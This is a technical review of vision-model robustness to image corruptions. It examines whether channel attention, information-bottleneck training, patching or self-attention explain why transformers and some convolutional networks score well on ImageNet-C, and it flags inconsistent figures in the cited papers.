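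Fu and colleagues report an average improvement of 30% in their abstract and 35.2% in their introduction. The larger figure agrees with the LIBERO results, where average success under corruption rose from 58.5% to 79.1%, a gain of about 21 percentage points, or 35% of the baseline's score. The smaller figure may include CALVIN, where the relative gain was about 8.5%. For real robots, they report in the introduction that StableVLA's success rate fell 31.7 percentage points less than the baseline's for picking up and placing objects, and 20.4 points less on average over four tasks. Each setting had only ten trials, so one failure moves a score by ten points.

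The ablations compare three projectors. The first number in each pair is the score on clean images, and the second is the average score over corruption severities 3 to 5.

| Projector | LIBERO | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Attention path and MLP | 96.6%, 79.1% | 4.17, 2.13 |
| Attention path only | 96.3%, 76.0% | 1.64, 1.44 |
| Attention path and MLP, softmax in place of sigmoid | 89.6%, 62.8% | 0.46, 0.46 |

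On CALVIN, the attention path alone retains 88% of its clean score, far more than the full model, but only because its clean score is so low. The filter seems to remove detail the robot needs.

Fu and colleagues take the softmax version's failure as confirmation that channels should not compete. But on CALVIN this version completed 0.46 tasks with or without corruption, which suggests that it never learned the tasks. On LIBERO-Object, where it did learn, it outperformed the sigmoid version under the heaviest Gaussian noise (83.0% against 64.8%) and under shot and impulse noise. If the sigmoid's advantage lay in filtering out uncorrelated noise, one would expect the sigmoid version to do better on these corruptions.

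StableVLA has no ablation with a simple channel gate, such as SE, or with an MLP enlarged to the same size. Either could show whether the robustness depends on comparing channels with one another, as the theory says, or whether any gate or some extra capacity would be enough. Differences in training could also affect the comparison on LIBERO, where Fu and colleagues compared their own trained model with the baseline's official checkpoints and set the rate at which the MLP path is switched off separately for each set of tasks. StableVLA is therefore good evidence that the projector matters for robustness, but much weaker evidence that the bottleneck is the reason.

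### Why compression is hard to measure

CEB can penalize information because it adds noise. An ordinary classifier or transformer has no noise at test time, so the information in its features is nearly meaningless as a measure of compression. Researchers have disputed for years whether networks compress as they train, and much of the dispute is about how to measure compression.

If a network without randomness gives a different output for each of the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the output identifies the image, so it carries $\log_2(1.28\text{ million})$, or about 20 bits, of information about which image it was. The same is true of every layer at which no two images have exactly the same features, whether the layer shrinks the effect of noise a thousandfold or amplifies it. If the images come from a continuous range instead of a finite list, the information is typically infinite.

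The information that a network's output carries about the label is also a poor measure of how well the network classifies. If every image has its own output, the output determines the label, so an untrained network with random weights would score as well as a trained one. In that case, the information bottleneck objective does not distinguish good classifiers from useless ones.

To get a finite number that changes, researchers often sort the outputs into bins and count how many bits of information the bin gives about the image. The result depends on how wide the bins are relative to the outputs. For example, one unit of a network might output 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for four photographs. Bins of width 0.5 would put two photographs in each of two bins, which gives 1 bit. If the outputs were ten times larger, they would fall into four bins and give 2 bits. If they were ten times smaller, they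 would all fall into one bin and give 0 bits. The next layer could undo either change by rescaling its weights, and the true answer is 2 bits in all three cases.

Binned estimates can still be useful because they show whether the outputs are bunched together relative to the bin size. But like counts of large eigenvalues and Awadhiya's effective dimension, they describe the geometry of a network's representations. A network can squeeze its tokens into a few directions without losing the ability to tell any two images apart.

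The same caution applies to CEB. Its penalty measures the information in the noisy code used in training, and the finished network is as deterministic as any other once the noise is switched off. Training places the codes for images of the same class close together and those for different classes far apart, compared with noise of size 1. This arrangement, or the smoothness that Lee and colleagues describe, is a more plausible direct cause of the robustness than the amount of information in the code.

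### From a loss function to ordinary transformers

The CEB results show that training a classifier to compress its features can make it more robust. They don't show that a transformer trained with the ordinary loss compresses its features. If anything, they suggest that the ResNets in the study kept irrelevant information when trained without the compression penalty, since otherwise the penalty would have had little to remove.

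Fischer and Alemi's setting also differs from that of FAN's theory. They compressed the final features of convolutional networks, with the class label as the target. Zhou and colleagues claim that every self-attention layer compresses its tokens, with the clean tokens as the target, even though no loss term encourages compression. CEB's effect is also much smaller than the difference to be explained. It lowered the mCE of an unaugmented ResNet-50 by 5 points, while the gap between such a network and a small vision transformer is about 20.

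Training vision transformers with CEB would address the question more directly. If self-attention already removes most irrelevant information, the CEB penalty should improve a transformer's robustness less than that of a ResNet with the same clean accuracy and training recipe. An equal improvement would suggest that self-attention does not remove this information and that the transformer's robustness comes from something else.

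## Do convolutional networks with channel attention do as well?

Some convolutional networks lose no more accuracy on corrupted images than small vision transformers, but the best-documented examples have no channel attention. Most of the evidence that channel attention helps convolutional networks comes from one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, and the size of the effect depends on a baseline figure that looks too low.

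A convolutional network with channel attention could do as well as a transformer in three senses. It might score as well on ImageNet-C as a transformer of similar size. Adding channel attention might improve a convolutional network as much as it improves a transformer, even if the transformer stays ahead. Or the convolutional network's features might form the same object-like clusters, as the grouping explanation requires. These results need not occur together, because a network can match a transformer's scores by means unrelated to clustering.

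### From a ResNet-50 to a small transformer

Zhou and colleagues upgraded a ResNet-50 in three steps and compared the result with ViT-S, their small vision transformer. They first trained the ResNet with the same DeiT recipe they used for the transformer. They then added squeeze-and-excitation (SE), which computes one gate per channel, to the output of each block. Finally, they replaced average pooling with strided convolution, which shrinks the feature map with learned weights. The final ResNet has 25 million parameters and the transformer has 22 million.

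| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention rate | mCE | Share of the mCE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.0% | 38.8% | 51% | 76.7 | |
| with the transformer recipe | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56% | 69.7 | 34% |
| and SE | 79.8% | 50.1% | 63% | 63.1 | 32% |
| and strided convolution | 80.2% | 52.1% | 65% | 61.6 | 7% |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 58.0% | 73% | 56.2 | 26% (still open) |

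The retention rate in the second row should be 56% (43.9 divided by 79.0), so the recipe improved retention. The paper prints 46%, which would mean that the recipe made the network more fragile.

The whole gap is 20.5 points of mCE. At face value, SE closes about a third of it, nearly as much as the training recipe does, and a quarter remains after all three changes. These shares depend on the starting point. If both networks use the transformer recipe from the beginning, the gap is 13.5 points, of which SE closes 49% and strided convolution 11%. The shares also depend on the order of the steps, since Zhou and colleagues tested SE only after the recipe and strided convolution only after SE.

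SE lowered the ResNet's mCE by 6.6 points. Among the transformers, FAN with SE was 6.2 points better than the plain network, though it also had other additions. On these figures, channel attention helps both kinds of network about equally.

### A baseline that looks too low

The estimate of SE's effect depends on the 43.9% that the ResNet-50 scored with the new recipe alone. Zhou and colleagues give other figures for what seems to be the same network. Their main comparison lists a ResNet-50 with 79% accuracy on clean images and 50.6% on corrupted ones. Their breakdown by corruption also gives an average of 50.6%, but its sixteen entries average 47.5%. If 50.6% is right, SE did not improve accuracy on corrupted images, because the network with SE scored 50.1%.

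Other groups' results also suggest that 43.9% is too low. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe for 300 epochs and report an error of 51.2 on ImageNet-C, or 48.8% accuracy. Bai and colleagues report an error of 50.3 after 300 epochs, or 49.7% accuracy. The conversion for Wang and colleagues assumes that they, like Bai and colleagues, report an undivided average error; both groups give 42.8 for DeiT-S. Fischer and Alemi's ResNet-50 with AutoAugment reached 49.2%, with lower clean accuracy than any of the others.

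Against a baseline of 49% or 50%, SE's gain would shrink from six points of accuracy to about one, and the recipe's contribution would grow from five points to about ten or eleven. Comparisons across groups are rough because pipelines and training details differ, but the three outside results are much closer to one another than to 43.9%. The 43.9% figure probably comes from a real training run that went badly, not a misprint, because it is consistent with the mCE of 69.7 that Zhou and colleagues report.

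RegNetX and RegNetY, two families of convolutional networks from 2020, differ mainly in that RegNetY has SE. Comparing matched pairs trained with the same recipe would therefore isolate the effect of SE on ImageNet-C better than this series does.

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that squeeze-and-excitation (SE) with a reduction factor of 4 improved the adversarial robustness of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An earlier study had found that SE with a factor of 16 reduced adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. When Peng, Xu and colleagues tested a range of factors, robustness fell as the factor increased.

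### The FAN block in ConvNeXt

Zhou and colleagues also applied the FAN block to ConvNeXt-T. Clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.5% and corrupted accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.8%, while the mCE fell from 54.8 to 53.1. The gain of 1.7 points is about a third of what the same block gave the plain transformer (4.8) and Swin-T (5.1).

Even this small gain is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives the unmodified ConvNeXt-T an mCE of 53.2, which would reduce the improvement to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues also do not make clear what they changed. The text beside the result discusses FAN-Hybrid, whose later stages use self-attention between patches. But the published small FAN-Hybrid scores 47.8, so the network that scores 53.1 must be a different one. If that network also uses self-attention between patches, the experiment does not test channel attention alone.

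A smaller gain would make sense if ConvNeXt already has some of what the FAN block adds. Both use depthwise convolutions, so the result fits the earlier suspicion that part of FAN's advantage over the plain transformer comes from its convolutions.

### Training both families alike

Bai and colleagues wanted to know how much of the transformer's lead came from its training. They compared a standard ResNet-50, without channel attention, with DeiT-S, and trained both for 100 epochs so that their clean accuracies were almost equal. These are their main results on ImageNet-C:

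| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 |

They found the best training recipe by changing one part at a time. A smoother learning-rate schedule lowered the error from 57.9 to 56.9. Switching to AdamW, the optimiser that transformers need, raised it to 59.3, so they kept the ResNet's optimiser. Combining two kinds of augmentation, random distortions and blending pairs of images, then lowered the error to 52.3.

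The best training recipe closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap. Copying the transformer's recipe exactly closed only 2.3 points, because that recipe suits transformers. Zhou and colleagues trained their ResNet with DeiT's recipe throughout their series, so a recipe tuned for the ResNet might have narrowed the remaining gap to ViT-S by several points.

After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S had a corruption error of 42.8 and ResNet-50 had 50.3, but DeiT-S was also more accurate on clean images. Bai and colleagues therefore compared it with ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and about the same clean accuracy (80.2% against 79.9%). ResNet-101 had an error of 45.8. The larger DeiT-B also had a lower error than ResNet-200, 38.0 against 40.8. At similar clean accuracy, the transformers' advantage was about three points, much less than the gap between a transformer and an old-style ResNet-50.

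Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer the robustness by distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S had an error of 54.2, only 1.4 points lower than without the teacher. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3, far lower than its teacher's 55.6. They concluded that the robustness lies in the transformer's architecture. However, distillation is a weak way to transfer robustness because the student copies the teacher only on the training images, and two networks that agree on those can still respond differently to fog or sensor noise.

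The same study found that training accounted for the whole difference in resistance to attacks. A ResNet-50 withstood an attack with textured patches on 19.7% of images, compared with 47.7% for DeiT-S. When Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet with random distortions and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, it reached 52.4%. This weakens the idea that only self-attention lets a network cope with a few bad patches, since a convolutional network can learn to do so from examples.

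None of these experiments shows which part of the transformer causes the remaining difference of three or four points, because DeiT-S differs from a ResNet in its patches, its normalisation and the reach of each layer as well as in attention.

### A network without attention

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the comparison by Bai and colleagues, tested this. They added other features of the transformer to ResNets, but no attention of any kind, and trained all the models with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. They kept computation close to that of DeiT-S, at about 4.6 billion operations per image.

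The experiments started with four versions of the ResNet block, all with depthwise convolution. In the basic version, the middle of the block has fewer channels than its ends. The other three are inverted, with four times as many channels in the middle, and differ in whether the depthwise convolution comes early, in the middle or late in the block. With these changes alone, the networks' errors on ImageNet-C were between 47.7 and 50.1, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 51.2 but well above DeiT-S's 42.8.

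Wang and colleagues then made three changes:

- **Patches.** A ResNet begins with overlapping filters that shrink the image gradually. They replaced these with a single layer that cuts the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a vision transformer does.
- **Larger kernels.** They enlarged the depthwise filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11, to imitate the long reach of attention.
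- **Fewer layers.** A ResNet block has three normalisation layers and three activation functions (the nonlinear steps such as ReLU). They kept one of each.

The table gives the error on corrupted images, which is 42.8 for DeiT-S. "Kernel" means an 11 by 11 kernel, except in the second row, where it means 7 by 7 because training was unstable at the larger size.

| Block | Start | Patches | Fewer layers | Patches and kernel | Patches and fewer layers | All three |
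|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50.1 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Inverted | 47.7 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, depthwise earlier | 47.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, depthwise later | 49.0 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

All four finished networks have a lower error than DeiT-S, and their clean accuracy is between 79.0% and 79.9%, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the average errors were between 41.2 and 41.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6. The lead over DeiT-S is therefore about a point, and they give no repeated runs for DeiT-S, so it is safer to call this a tie. A tie still shows that a network can reach this score without attention.

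Most of the improvement came from the patches, which lowered the error by 4.0 to 5.8 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The gain depended on patch size, since patches of 4 by 4 pixels did not help in three of the four designs and 8 by 8 patches gave an intermediate result. Larger patches may help by averaging out more pixel noise, but Wang and colleagues report a single ImageNet-C figure per network, so their results don't show whether the gain comes mainly from the noise corruptions.

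Patch size alone could explain the earlier difference between DeiT and Swin, whose patches are 4 by 4 pixels. In Wang and colleagues' networks, which have no attention that could be restricted to windows, increasing the patch size from 4 to 16 pixels lowered the error by 4.8 to 6.9 points. DeiT-S leads Swin-T by only 2.7 points of accuracy on corrupted images in Zhou and colleagues' figures.

Using fewer layers helped modestly on its own, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, but the effect depended on which activation remained. Keeping the wrong activation raised the error of the second inverted design from 47.9 to 65.0. Two rows for different block designs are identical in every column, including the 47.0 in the table above, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

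Larger kernels alone also improved robustness, until the gains levelled off. But in networks that already had patches and fewer layers, the larger kernel lowered the error by 0.6 or 0.7 points in two designs and raised it by 0.4 and 0.9 in the others. Enlarging the kernel is the change that most resembles self-attention's ability to connect distant patches, and it contributed the least to the final networks.

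These networks still mix information across much of the image. With 16-pixel patches, the feature map has 14 by 14 positions for most of the network's depth, so an 11 by 11 filter centered on the map covers 121 of the 196 positions. But the filter's weights are fixed, so it cannot group the patches of a dog by their similarity. A network that mixes patches over a wide area with fixed weights can therefore match a small transformer on ImageNet-C.

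Wang and colleagues chose the block positions by comparing results in tables that include ImageNet-C. This favours their networks a little, even though they did not train on the corruptions. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool classifiers, the new networks reached 11.8% to 14.0% accuracy at the ordinary image size, while DeiT-S reached 19.9%. They did better than DeiT-S on sketches, cartoons and paintings.

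The result also holds at a larger scale. Of four networks the size of DeiT-B, three had errors between 35.1 and 35.6 and the fourth had 38.8, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B. Wang and colleagues trained these four networks with ConvNeXt's recipe, so the comparison with DeiT-B is less controlled than the one between small networks.

None of these networks has SE, so a convolutional network can match a transformer without channel attention. These results don't show whether adding SE would improve the networks further.

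### Turning convolutions into attention

The opposite experiment keeps a trained convolutional network and gives it self-attention. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021), in *Transformed CNNs*, used the fact that self-attention can imitate a convolution. A 3 by 3 filter combines nine positions, so nine attention heads can reproduce it if each head looks at one of those positions and ignores what the patches contain. The weights of head $h$ are

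$$a_{ij}^{h}=(1-\sigma(\lambda_h))\,\mathrm{softmax}_j(\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j)+\sigma(\lambda_h)\,p_{ij}^{h}.$$

Here $p_{ij}^{h}$ depends only on the distance and direction from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\sigma(\lambda_h)$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The head behaves like part of a convolution when the gate is near 1 and like ordinary self-attention, based on similarity, when it is near 0. d'Ascoli and colleagues started each $\lambda_h$ at 1, which gives a gate of 0.73, and loaded the trained filters into the attention layers. They converted only the last stage of the network, where the feature map is small, and fine-tuned for 50 epochs.

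The converted networks were much more robust. The smallest, built from ResNet50-RS, improved in accuracy from 36.8% to 48.0% on ImageNet-C and from 78.8% to 81.0% on clean images. Five larger networks gained between 4.6 and 8.8 points on ImageNet-C. The smallest network's improvement grew with the severity of the corruption and was especially large for low contrast, bad weather and blur. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that attention helps to isolate objects from the background, and show attention maps in which the shape of the central object becomes clearer from layer to layer. In most of the converted layers, many heads came to attend less by position and more by content.

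Judging by their parameter count, the networks almost certainly had SE before the conversion, although d'Ascoli and colleagues do not say so. ResNet50-RS has 36 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 25 million. SE adds about 2.5 million to a ResNet-50 with the standard reduction factor of 16, and about 10 million with a factor of 4, which would account for nearly all of the difference. If they did have SE, a convolutional network with channel attention gained a further eleven points after it also received self-attention.

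This comparison does not show that self-attention caused the gain, because fine-tuning changed other things too. The smallest network was first trained on images of 160 by 160 pixels, then fine-tuned at 224 by 224, the size d'Ascoli and colleagues used for the ImageNet-C test. The fine-tuning also used DeiT's heavy augmentation. A control without self-attention, fine-tuned in the same way, reached 80.4% on clean images, against 81.0% with self-attention. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounted for 1.6 of the 2.2 points gained on clean images. For the larger networks, self-attention added 0.3 to 0.5 points over the control.

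They give no ImageNet-C score for the control, and the argument depends on that score. If self-attention accounted for the same share of the gain on corrupted images as on clean ones, it would have contributed about 3 of the 11 points. The share could be larger, since robustness and clean accuracy often change independently, but augmentation alone is known to have a large effect on ImageNet-C scores.

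Even with channel attention and some self-attention, the converted networks were less robust than a transformer of their size. The converted ResNet50-RS, with 38 million parameters, scored 48.0%, while DeiT-S, with 22 million, scored 55.4% in the same table. Only the converted ResNet200-RS, with 96 million parameters, and larger converted networks scored higher than DeiT-S. In contrast, Wang and colleagues' networks, which have neither kind of attention, did as well as transformers. The converted networks may have done worse because of the design of their early layers, since they kept their original ResNet stages and started from small filters instead of large patches.

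### Equal pretraining

The comparisons so far concern networks trained on the standard ImageNet set of 1.28 million images. The ranking could change with more data. Zhou and colleagues compare one pair of large networks pretrained on ImageNet-22K and fine-tuned at a resolution of 384 pixels. ConvNeXt-B, which has no attention, reached 86.8% clean accuracy and an mCE of 43.1. FAN-L-Hybrid reached 87.1% and an mCE of 36.0.

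Without the extra data, the same networks had mCEs of 46.8 (ConvNeXt) and 43.0 (FAN). Pretraining and the higher resolution together lowered FAN's mCE by 7.0 points and ConvNeXt's by 3.7, which widened the gap between them from 3.8 to 7.1. The higher resolution made almost no difference, at least for FAN.

Large hybrid networks with both kinds of attention may therefore make better use of extra data than purely convolutional ones. The comparison does not show which kind of attention matters, because FAN-L-Hybrid has both. Size does not explain its lead over ConvNeXt-B, because it has 77 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million.

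Comparing one pair of networks gives only weak evidence for a general rule. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested many pretrained networks, from early convolutional ones to recent transformers, under a unified evaluation. They concluded that larger models and more training data do not necessarily improve robustness, and that large models gain little robustness for the extra computation. The benefit of pretraining seems to depend on the network, so a fair comparison of the two families needs several sizes and several data sets for each.

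### The same clusters?

A convolutional network could resist corruptions as well as a transformer without grouping patches the same way. Zhou and colleagues drew cluster pictures for FAN, an ordinary vision transformer and convolutional networks, and judged FAN's clusters much clearer. They did not score the pictures or report eigenvalue counts for any convolutional network, so their comparison of the two families rests on how the examples look. They also did not compare a ResNet's clusters with and without SE.

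In principle, SE can tighten clusters without any attention between patches. Suppose four patches each have two channels, the first responding to the dog and the second carrying irrelevant texture. The two dog patches are (2, 1) and (2, 0), and the two lawn patches are (0, 1) and (0, 0). If SE multiplies the first channel by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, the dog patches become (1.8, 0.1) and (1.8, 0), and the lawn patches become (0, 0.1) and (0, 0). The distance between the two dog patches falls from 1 to 0.1, while the distance between the centers of the dog and lawn clusters falls only from 2 to 1.8.

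The eigenvalues of the affinity matrix change from 8.6 and 1.4 to 6.5 and 0.015. The number of eigenvalues above a threshold of 0.1 therefore drops from two to one, which Zhou and colleagues would take as a sign of grouping. A convolutional network with SE could show the same drop as a transformer, even though each gate treats every position alike.

But a gate can only scale what a patch already contains. If frost hides the dog in the second patch and its features become (0, 0), no gate can change them, and the patch looks exactly like lawn. To recover the dog, the network has to bring in information from the neighbouring patch, as a convolution or self-attention can. Channel attention cannot do this, although it can suppress irrelevant channels across the whole image.
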